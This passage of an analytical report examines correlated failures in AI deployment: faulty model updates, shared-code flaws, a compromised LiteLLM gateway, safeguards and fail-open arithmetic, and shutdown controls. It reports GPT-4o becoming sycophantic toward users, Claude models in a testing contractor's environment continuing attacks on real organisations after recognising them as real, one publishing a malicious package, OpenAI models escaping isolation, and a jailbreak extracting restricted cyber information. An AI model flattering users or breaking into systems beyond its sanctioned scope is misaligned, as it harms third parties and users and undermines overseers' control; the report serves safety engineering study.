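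Variety also slowed the repair. Anthropic had a fix for the routing error on 4 September, but did not finish installing it on its own service and Vertex AI until 16 September, and on Bedrock until 18 September. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company closed the incident on the evening of 17 September, before the Bedrock installation was finished.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

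A change to a model's weights reaches everyone who uses that version, whatever chip or data centre serves them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI did not publish how many people received the update, but the upper limit is roughly 500 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

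The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was a new reward signal. During part of training, software scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

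OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
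- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague warning against good numbers, and it chose the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a staged rollout, but more stages would not have corrected its misleading result. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of data had helped cause the problem in training. A model that gets good ratings by flattering people will also do well in a trial that counts good ratings. The defect and the trial's failure to catch it therefore had a common cause, much as CrowdStrike's faulty rule and the validator that approved it were both based on the same wrong number of input fields. A test that scored flattery directly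 would have been more independent, and OpenAI has since added one to its launch process.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users did not have to repair anything themselves, unlike the owners of the Windows machines that CrowdStrike's file had crashed. A developer can quickly update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but restoring the previous version could not reverse decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

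### Later cases, and the limits of monitoring

Anthropic had another series of faults in March and April 2026. Its account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product itself. The changes were not in the models or the software that runs them, so developers who called the models directly were not affected.

Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, lowering Claude's default reasoning effort because long waits had made the program appear frozen. This setting controls how long Claude works on a problem before answering. Users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

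The second was a bug. Claude keeps a record of its earlier reasoning during a session, and from 26 March the software was supposed to clear old parts of it just once, when someone returned to the session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared them at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's engineers, as the old workaround had hidden the compiler fault the year before. When Anthropic later reran its automated code review on the faulty change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, but by then the engineers knew which change to examine.

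The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, but one test in a later, broader set of evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The shared instruction had made both models worse, although each had its own weights.

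| Fault | Layer | Reached users | Corrected everywhere | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Model weights | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude routing error | Router | 5 August 2025 | 18 September | 44 |
| Claude corrupted output | Inference software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude compiler fault | Compiler | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September or later | At least 17 |
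| Claude Code, lower effort | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Product software | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code, length limits | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare noticed their crashes far sooner. Monitoring usually counts failed requests and measures response times, and a crash changes both. An answer that flatters the user or contains a Thai word can arrive on time without an error code, so ordinary monitoring counts it as a success. Slowness is easier to detect. For example, OpenAI says its engineers traced one slowdown in Codex to a configuration error.

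Complaints can reveal faults that monitoring misses, but they don't prove that a fault exists. After many reports that Codex was getting worse, OpenAI's engineers investigated and found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the reports to a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features. An operator that reversed a change whenever complaints rose would often reverse the wrong change.

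### Flaws copied between inference engines

Companies that use different inference engines may still share a flaw, because developers copy code from one project to another. In 2024 Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running AI models, that could let an attacker run programs on the server. Oligo then found nearly the same flaw in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. The company named the pattern ShadowMQ.

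The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang, where the affected file opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Meta's and Nvidia's engineers may simply have used the same convenient function from the same public library. Either way, an organisation that ran vLLM on its main servers and SGLang on its backups had less protection than two independently written programs would have given it.

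Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. Maintainers can fix a library once, and every engine that loads it gets the fix with its next update. But each copy needs its own repair, by people who may not know that the original was faulty. Meta corrected Llama Stack in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia followed in May 2025, and Modular in June. The other two projects still had no complete fix when Oligo published its findings. Oligo demonstrated the flaw on two engines but described no real attack that used it, so ShadowMQ is evidence of a shared weakness but not of the engines ever failing together.

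### The compromised LiteLLM gateway

On 24 March 2026, attackers reached many operators at once through the gateway LiteLLM by publishing two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases, and found that another package, Telnyx, had been compromised in the same way.

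Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available and how often they were downloaded. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the period as about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI runs the index and blocked the files itself. It also received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone according to the two shorter accounts.

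The number of victims is unknown. Automated systems may have downloaded the package many times for the same organisation, and some copies may never have been installed on a computer with anything worth stealing.

The attack spread quickly because many systems always fetch the newest version. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been roughly 260,000 during the 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are about 45 per cent of that, which matches PyPI's estimate that between 40 and 50 per cent of installations don't specify a version. Hnyk also identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the compromised versions. A developer could therefore have installed LiteLLM unknowingly as part of a tool for building AI agents.

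Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service and anyone who stayed on an earlier version that day were also safe. By contrast, staying on an older version had not protected CrowdStrike's customers.

A gateway also needs an access key for every AI company it calls. An organisation that used LiteLLM to switch between Claude and OpenAI's models might have had to replace its keys for both companies. If it turned off the gateway while investigating, programs that reached the models only through LiteLLM would have lost access to both companies' models at the same time.

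## Safeguards that run on the same stack as the model

The safeguards around an AI model often get their servers, logins and updates from the same sources as the model. The worst faults in these shared systems stop the safeguards but leave the model running.

### What each layer shares with the model

Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI, its service for OpenAI's models, describes a content filter that works alongside the model and uses a group of classifiers to check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. A service whose model can also act, for example by running commands or sending messages, usually also needs an action monitor to check what the model does, logs to record it, and people to review the cases the monitor flags.

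| Layer | What it may share with the model | What can happen if the shared part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | Servers, gateway, router | Requests reach the model unchecked, or the service refuses them all |
| Output classifier | Servers, inference software | Answers go out unchecked, or users get none |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | The model's weights | A new version of the model changes what the classifier catches |
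| Action monitor | Credentials, network, sometimes the same underlying model | The model keeps acting unwatched, or has to wait |
| Logs | Storage, network | The model leaves no record for anyone to check |
| Human review | Login system, logs, the monitor's choice of cases | Reviewers see an empty queue, which looks like good news |

Losing all the shared servers is often the least dangerous of these failures. If a power cut stops the model and its classifiers together, the model produces no answers that need checking. Moving the classifiers to another building would be worse in this respect, because a power cut there could leave the model running without them. A copy of the logs in another place, under another login, is useful even when the model has stopped, because people need logs most after something has gone wrong.

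Partial faults are more dangerous than full outages. If a classifier has to log in to fetch its rules and the model doesn't, a failure of the login service stops the classifier while the model keeps running. In a similar failure during the AWS outage of October 2025, expired credentials took otherwise healthy database machines out of service.

A routing error like the one at Anthropic in 2025 could also let requests bypass a safeguard that a company had installed on only some of its servers. Nothing suggests that requests skipped a safety check during the Anthropic error.

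Some safeguards also depend on the model's weights. Classifiers called probes read the numbers a model computes as it runs, so they can fail if an update to the weights changes what those numbers mean. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Three that read only the text of a prompt each blocked exactly the same share of harmful prompts on both models. The probes' results varied with the model. One, trained separately for each model, blocked 21 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests on Vicuna and 44 per cent on Llama 2. A company that updates its model therefore has to test its probes again, even if the probes' code has not changed.

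### Fail open and fail closed

When a safeguard doesn't respond, a system that fails open lets the request through unchecked, and one that fails closed refuses it. Companies can have commercial reasons to fail open. For example, a shop might prefer an unfiltered assistant to an unavailable one on its busiest day of the year.

Several parties may make this choice for the same request. The provider decides what happens when its own filter stops, a gateway may run another filter with its own setting, and the customer decides how its program handles an error. Microsoft warns developers that an application's configuration and design may affect how filtering behaves. Two products that use the same filter may therefore be protected differently.

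The cost of failing open is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier misses 1 harmful request in 10,000 while it is working (m), and is out of action for 0.1 per cent of the time (u). If it fails open, every harmful request that arrives while it is out of action gets through:

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

Suppose a safety classifier misses 1 in 10,000 harmful requests when it is running and is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service lets requests through unchecked during outages, the overall miss rate is about 11 in 10,000, and 10 of the 11 come from the outages. If the service refuses all requests during outages, the miss rate stays at 1 in 10,000, but nobody can use the service for those 43 minutes.

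The table gives the number of harmful requests in 10,000 that get past a classifier that fails open.

| Misses while the classifier works | Out of action 0.01 per cent of the time | Out of action 0.1 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 110 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

Outages cause few of a poor classifier's misses but nearly all of a very good one's. On the figures in the right-hand column, a company that made its classifier ten times more accurate, going from 1 miss to 0.1, would let through only 8 per cent fewer harmful requests. It would gain far more by keeping the classifier running or by failing closed.

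Sharing servers between two classifiers has a similar effect. Suppose a request classifier and an output classifier each miss 1 harmful case in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each also fails open 0.1 per cent of the time. If their outages are also unrelated, about 1.2 harmful cases in 10,000 get past both. If they run on the same servers and always go down together, about 11 in 10,000 do. These shared outages, which the beta factor measures, add a small probability of failure that another classifier on the same servers cannot reduce.

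Failing closed, which means refusing requests while the classifier is down, blocks mostly harmless requests because harmful ones are rare. A service might receive 100 million requests a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. If the classifier is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the service would refuse about 100,000 requests a month to stop, on average, one harmful one. That would not be worthwhile if the classifier detects insults, but it could be if the classifier detects requests for help with a weapon that might kill thousands.

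The disruption from failing closed also depends on whether the failures are scattered or continuous. If the classifier times out on 1 request in 1,000 at random, failing closed causes very little disruption, because a refused user can try again and will nearly always succeed. During a continuous outage of 43 minutes, trying again doesn't help, and the repeated requests can overload the classifier as it recovers, as retries did in the metastable failures described earlier.

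A safeguard can also return a wrong result that looks valid, as Cloudflare's older proxy did when it gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A rule for handling missing answers has no effect in that case, because the safeguard did return an answer.

### A judge that declined to judge

The formula assumes that a classifier's outages are unrelated to its input. This is reasonable for a power cut, but less so when the classifier is a language model, because it may refuse to process harmful material.

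Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into this problem while testing safeguards, using a language model as a grader to decide whether each answer from the model under test was harmful. The grader refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers (3 per cent), and these refusals were concentrated where the researchers' attacks had succeeded. A second grader from a different developer judged all 240 and found 167 harmful.

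Counting a missing verdict as "not harmful", which is equivalent to failing open, would have understated the attacks' success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. A monitor in a live service could make the same error if it were built on a model trained to avoid harmful topics, and it would do so most often on the cases it is meant to catch.

A classifier that misses 1 harmful request in 10,000 and fails open on 1 request in 1,000 overall lets through about 11 harmful requests in 10,000 if all requests are equally likely to make it fail. If harmful requests are ten times as likely as others to make it fail, it lets through about 101 in 10,000. An operator who measured only the overall failure rate would see 0.1 per cent in both cases.

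### One testing contractor and four AI developers

Companies test what a model can do before they release it, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. Tests of hacking skill protect outsiders mainly through isolation, by having the model attack made-up companies on a network that should have no connection to the internet. In 2026 the same contractor ran such tests for four large AI developers, and models from all four broke into real systems.

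According to ComplexDiscovery, the contractor was Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs. Anthropic reported the problem first. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three Claude models that reached the internet from Irregular's test environment and entered the systems of three organisations.

OpenAI reported its own case on 4 August. Two days later Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems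 in May.

In a separate event in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at its four customers had one cause. She concludes that the cases are mainly about how companies manage a supplier, and much less about four developers losing control of four models. In nuclear engineers' terms, the root cause was an error in setting up the test environment, and the coupling mechanism was the contractor that all four companies hired.

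### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference in London on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He must have meant the day of discovery, because Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July.

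The two companies also differ on how far the error extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. Both accounts can be true only if Irregular uses "scenario" to mean a larger set-up shared by several exercises. If the four developers used the same exercises, their models may also have attacked some of the same organisations, so adding up the victims in the developers' reports could count some organisations more than once.

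Anthropic's mistaken belief that the environment had no internet access undermined several protections. It gave Anthropic little reason to watch the tests closely, and it led Anthropic to tell Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no connection to the outside. Claude's safety training couldn't help much while the model took real companies for part of the exercise. Because the same misunderstanding undermined both the network isolation and the model's own judgement, they were not independent safeguards in this case.

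Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products, so it left these out. That made isolation the only barrier outside the model. Anthropic states that its usual safeguards would have blocked what the models did, but it doesn't describe a test of that claim.

The models responded differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

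- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued the attack. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

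Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison because the three models faced different situations. Still, the comparison suggests that Constantin's distinction between a supplier's error and a model's behaviour is too sharp. The open connection exposed every model to real systems, and each model's response affected how much damage followed.

Nobody noticed the intrusions for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days before. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it reached had not detected the intrusions either.

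Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, about 1 in 23,500. Occasional spot checks would have been a poor way to find them, since someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one. Anthropic lists better options that it and Irregular could have used, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as the tests ran.

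Sharing a contractor also has an advantage. Suppose a contractor has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a test network open. If four developers hire four unrelated contractors, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 4 per cent, and the chance that all four are is 1 in 100 million. If all four share one contractor, both chances are 1 per cent. The expected number of affected developers is 0.04 either way, but the shared contractor causes fewer incidents, each affecting all four developers. A shared contractor can also repair the fault for all its customers once any of them finds it. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, after Anthropic contacted it on 27 July.

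### Shared behaviour

The failures described so far come from shared machines, software, suppliers or assumptions about a system, but safeguards can also fail together because they make the same mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss the same harmful request, even if they run on different continents for different companies. No alarm goes off because every server is working. Moving one classifier to another host would not fix this, and training it on different examples would not protect it from a power cut.

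Dung and Mai compared seven methods and judged which of seven conditions might make each one fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in a model's abilities, a model learning early to pretend to share human goals, and checking work being hardly easier than doing it.

Three methods fit easily into the way companies already train models, and they have almost the same weaknesses. One trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a person or a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and the last two also vulnerable to secret cooperation between AI systems. Combining all three would add little protection against those five.

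Other combinations seem to share fewer weaknesses. Dung and Mai find only one in common between debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. With both methods, a model may behave well in training and apply what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere. Six of the seven methods have this weakness.

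These are Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two methods that share a condition might both fail under it, but the table of weaknesses can't show how likely that is. They also left out monitoring of models in use, which covers most of the safeguards that companies place around a running model.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven such safeguards by placing them around Vicuna, one at a time, and running an automated attack against each. They recorded which of 100 harmful behaviours the attack still obtained with each safeguard in place, then calculated how strongly the results agreed for each pair of safeguards. On their scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means the attack succeeded on exactly the same behaviours.

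This kind of correlation can be turned into a rate of joint failure. If two safeguards examine the same request, miss it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each miss 1 request in 100 and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the probability that both miss the same request is 0.00109. The beta-factor model gives almost the same result with a beta of 0.1.

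One of the seven, a separate classifier model, blocked nearly everything. The average correlation among the other six was 0.585. Repeated runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620 with one another, and no pair of safeguards agreed measurably more than that. Much of the agreement among safeguards must therefore come from something that was there before any safeguard was added.

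The safeguards' results probably agree because some harmful behaviours are much easier to obtain from the model than others. Easy ones get past most safeguards and hard ones get past few, so the results would agree even if the safeguards had nothing in common. When the researchers adjusted for how often the attack obtained each behaviour from the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the association for this attack and model, but 48 per cent with a different attack and 34 per cent on Llama 2. Both models are small and date from 2023.

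These correlations can't go directly into the formula above. The formula applies only when two safeguards examine the same request, but the researchers attacked each safeguard with its own set of prompts. When they gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both let through the same answers.

The safeguards also performed worse together than separate tests had suggested. The best of the six weaker safeguards let 65 per cent of attacks through on its own. Based on the separate results, all six together should have let through 47 per cent, but they let through 57 per cent. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Adding layers can therefore block some harmless requests even without an outage, as failing closed does during one.

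The strong classifier let through 3 per cent of the first kind of attack and 19 per cent of the second, although the second used about a thirtieth as many attempts. A company that had tested the classifier against only the first kind would have overestimated how much protection it gave.

### Is the shared model the cause?

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared model to explain why safeguards around it fail together, since every safeguard depends in some way on how that model behaves. Their results could have another cause, but they don't rule this one out. Difficulty was measured on the unprotected model, and a behaviour may be easy to obtain because that model has a weakness there, so the 71 per cent could be partly an effect of the shared model. It could also come from the list of behaviours, which may include some that are easy to obtain from any model.

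The rest of the association may have other causes. The same automated grader scored every safeguard, and it sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The harmful behaviours all came from one benchmark, and the way it was built may have introduced patterns of its own.

A direct test would keep the safeguards fixed and change only the model beneath them. If the shared model causes the remaining association, a model with more robust safety training should lower it. Llama 2 refuses harmful requests far more readily than Vicuna, but after the researchers allowed for difficulty, the average correlation was slightly higher on Llama 2 (0.187) than on Vicuna (0.171). The unadjusted average of only 0.285 on Llama 2 is weak support for the prediction, because the attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 behaviours instead of 74, which makes correlations harder to estimate. The two models also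 differ in many ways besides their safety training, and the researchers had to retrain the probes for Llama 2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shared model.

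## Shutdown controls that depend on the system they must stop

If the safeguards around an AI model fail, its operator can still turn the model off. To do that, engineers need a login, a network, and software that passes their command to the machines. One fault can break these along with the system they control. Facebook, the Canadian telephone company Rogers, and OpenAI have all lost their controls in this way.

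### The steps of a shutdown

To stop a system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the system, log in and send a command. The machines have to carry out the command, and someone has to check that it worked. Each step needs services that may also support the system being stopped.

| Step | What it usually needs | A case where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring, logs and a network to deliver them | Rogers engineers could not read the error logs of their crashed routers (2022) |
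| Decide | People with authority who can reach one another | Rogers staff had phones that ran on the failed network (2022) |
| Log in | A sign-in service, or a badge for the door | AWS and Cloudflare customers could not log in to their dashboards (2025) |
| Send the command | A network and a control plane | OpenAI's control plane was too busy to accept commands (2024) |
| Carry it out | Working software on each machine, sometimes in another company's hands | Anthropic had to ask AWS to withdraw two models (2026) |
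| Confirm | Monitoring that reflects what users get | Claude Fable 5 apparently still answered an hour after Anthropic announced its suspension (2026) |

All six steps have to work. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chain works 99.4 per cent of the time (0.999⁶). If all six depend on one login service that works 99.9 per cent of the time, and nothing else fails, the chain also works 99.9 per cent of the time. So sharing a service among the steps does no harm, unlike sharing one among redundant safeguards. Problems arise when the steps share a service with the system they are supposed to stop.

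### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network that the company calls its backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to measure the backbone's spare capacity, but it disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug, according to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day.

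The engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way because the network was down. Their out-of-band access, a separate route kept for emergencies, was down too, and the account doesn't explain why. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also failed because they relied on Facebook's own DNS servers, which were unreachable.

Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where they lost more time because the company had made the sites hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. An employee told a New York Times reporter that the electronic badges had also stopped working, according to TechTarget, but Facebook's account doesn't mention badges. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM. It lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022),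 a conference talk by an employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Facebook considers the delay acceptable because strong physical security helps every day and an outage like this should be rare. That is reasonable for a social network, which does little harm while it is off. The tradeoff would be different if the delayed engineers were trying to stop a system that was still running.

### Rogers, July 2022

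The Rogers outage lasted 26 hours, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Mobile phones, home internet and calls to the emergency number 9-1-1 all failed because the mobile and fixed networks shared one core. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (Xona Partners, 2024), written for the regulator, explains the causes.

Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. While tidying up settings, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers had no overload limit, and the excess data crashed them within minutes. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high-risk at the start, but its risk formula lowered the rating to "Low" after the earlier phases went well, so the change skipped laboratory testing. But each phase made different changes, so the success of the first five was little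 evidence that the sixth would be safe.

Rogers ran its management network, which engineers use to inspect and repair equipment, over the same core network. Its operations centre had no connection through another provider. Staff also used Rogers phones, so the people in charge of the response had trouble talking to each other in the early hours, until the company sent out SIM cards from competitors. Without the routers' error logs, engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and did not know which to undo.

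Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers. It told the CRTC in a letter of 10 July 2026 that all of Xona's recommended measures were in place, according to the regulator's *General Information* page on the case.

### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI's outage is the closest of the three to an AI shutdown, because the control plane that failed manages the servers that run its models. OpenAI uses a program called Kubernetes to organise its servers into hundreds of groups called clusters. On 11 December 2024 it installed a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements, to make its systems more reliable. The service made every server send requests that took a lot of computation to its cluster's control plane. Each request took more computation in a bigger cluster, so the large clusters' control planes failed. OpenAI had tested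 the service on a cluster too small to show the problem.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* gives the times, all Pacific:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The change starts to reach the clusters |
| 3:13 | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 | Engineers identify the cause; customers notice the first minor trouble |
| 3:20 | The change reaches the last clusters |
| 3:27 | Engineers begin to move traffic away from the affected clusters |
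| 3:40 | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 | The last cluster recovers |

The engineers diagnosed the problem almost immediately, but the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover and the last took more than four hours. To remove the telemetry service, they had to send a command to the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface and added servers to the control plane until they had enough control to delete the service.

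Customers could still use the models at first, even though the control plane was already failing. The models' servers find one another through a directory that depends on the control plane, and saved copies of the directory lasted for up to about 20 minutes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee access to an overloaded control plane and promised to build "break-glass" access for emergencies.

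Facebook, Rogers and OpenAI were all trying to repair a service, which can be harder than stopping one. OpenAI's engineers could still redirect traffic 11 minutes after they found the cause, and cutting off all requests to a model stops it from answering. Cutting off new requests may not be enough to stop an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks, because an agent that already has its instructions can keep working without new ones. To stop it, engineers would have to reach the machine it runs on or the accounts it uses.

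### Stops that fail and stops that spread

A stop command can have no effect, or one fault or command can stop everything, including systems that should have kept running. On 4 October 2021, a single command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, and engineers then had no working command to reconnect them.

Engineers can make a system halt by itself whenever it loses contact with its controller, so that it stops even if a shutdown command never arrives. Many machines have a switch of this kind, such as the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. But if many systems depend on the same controller, its failure halts them all.

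Facebook's DNS servers followed a similar rule. They sat in small facilities around the world, and each facility announced to the rest of the internet how to reach its servers. A facility that lost contact with the main data centres withdrew its announcement, because the fault was most likely in its own connection. When the whole backbone failed, every facility lost contact and withdrew its announcement. The servers still worked, but other computers could not reach them. Losing one facility this way would have been harmless, but losing all of them broke the tools that engineers needed for the repair.

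The longer a system waits before halting, the less likely a controller outage is to stop it, but the longer a faulty server can run out of reach. Suppose the servers running an AI model halt after five minutes without contact from their controller. A faulty server that cannot be reached would run for five minutes at most, but any controller outage longer than that would stop the whole service. With a three-hour wait, the service would just survive a controller outage as long as the DynamoDB failure of October 2025, but not one as long as Facebook's or Rogers's. A faulty server could also run for three hours with nobody able to stop it.

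AWS's lease system is a compromise between stopping and continuing. A machine without a lease keeps its existing servers running but can't start new ones. An AI agent could similarly finish its current action without beginning another. That would limit the damage from either stopping abruptly or continuing unchecked, provided each action is short and harmless enough to finish.

Restarting systems after a mass halt can cause another failure. Power use at individual Facebook data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and the company feared that bringing everything back at once would overload its electrical systems and caches. It restored the load gradually, drawing on drills in which it turns off a data centre or a whole region, but it had never practised losing the entire backbone.

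### Why average uptime is misleading

An operator might find that its control path, meaning everything between the engineer and the machines, works 99.9 per cent of the time. This is the chance that it works at a random moment, and the chance may be lower in an emergency whose cause can also break the control path.

Let a be the average uptime and c the share of emergencies whose cause also disables the control path. If the path is otherwise as reliable as usual:

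P(control path fails in an emergency) = c + (1 − c)(1 − a)

| Share of emergencies that also disable the controls (c) | Chance that the controls fail in an emergency, at 99.9 per cent uptime | The same at 99.99 per cent uptime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10.1 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50.1 per cent | 50.0 per cent |

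Unless c is very small, almost all of the risk comes from c, so making the control path ten times more reliable on ordinary days hardly reduces the risk.

Ordinary monitoring can't reveal c. Suppose a company has one real emergency in ten years, lasting four hours, and its control path is down for those four hours and no others. Four hours out of 87,600 is about 0.005 per cent, so the path has an uptime of 99.995 per cent despite failing in the only emergency.

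There is little evidence for estimating c. In each of the three outages above, the cause also disabled the controls, but these outages are well known partly for that reason. An operator that keeps its controls usually repairs the fault quickly and has less to explain afterwards, so a sample of famous outages exaggerates how often controls are lost. A second control path helps only if it survives the emergencies that disable the first. Facebook's out-of-band access was meant to do this but failed in the same outage.

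AI systems could cause such emergencies themselves. If a defect made thousands of AI agents start new jobs without limit, their requests could overload a control plane as the telemetry service did, and engineers would need that same control plane to remove the agents. Then c would be high for the emergency that matters most, even if the control plane had been reliable for years.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

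Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the United States government ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers, including those who used it through other companies.

The warning came from Amazon, which hosts and sells Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this on Thursday 11 June. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. On Friday the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the model.

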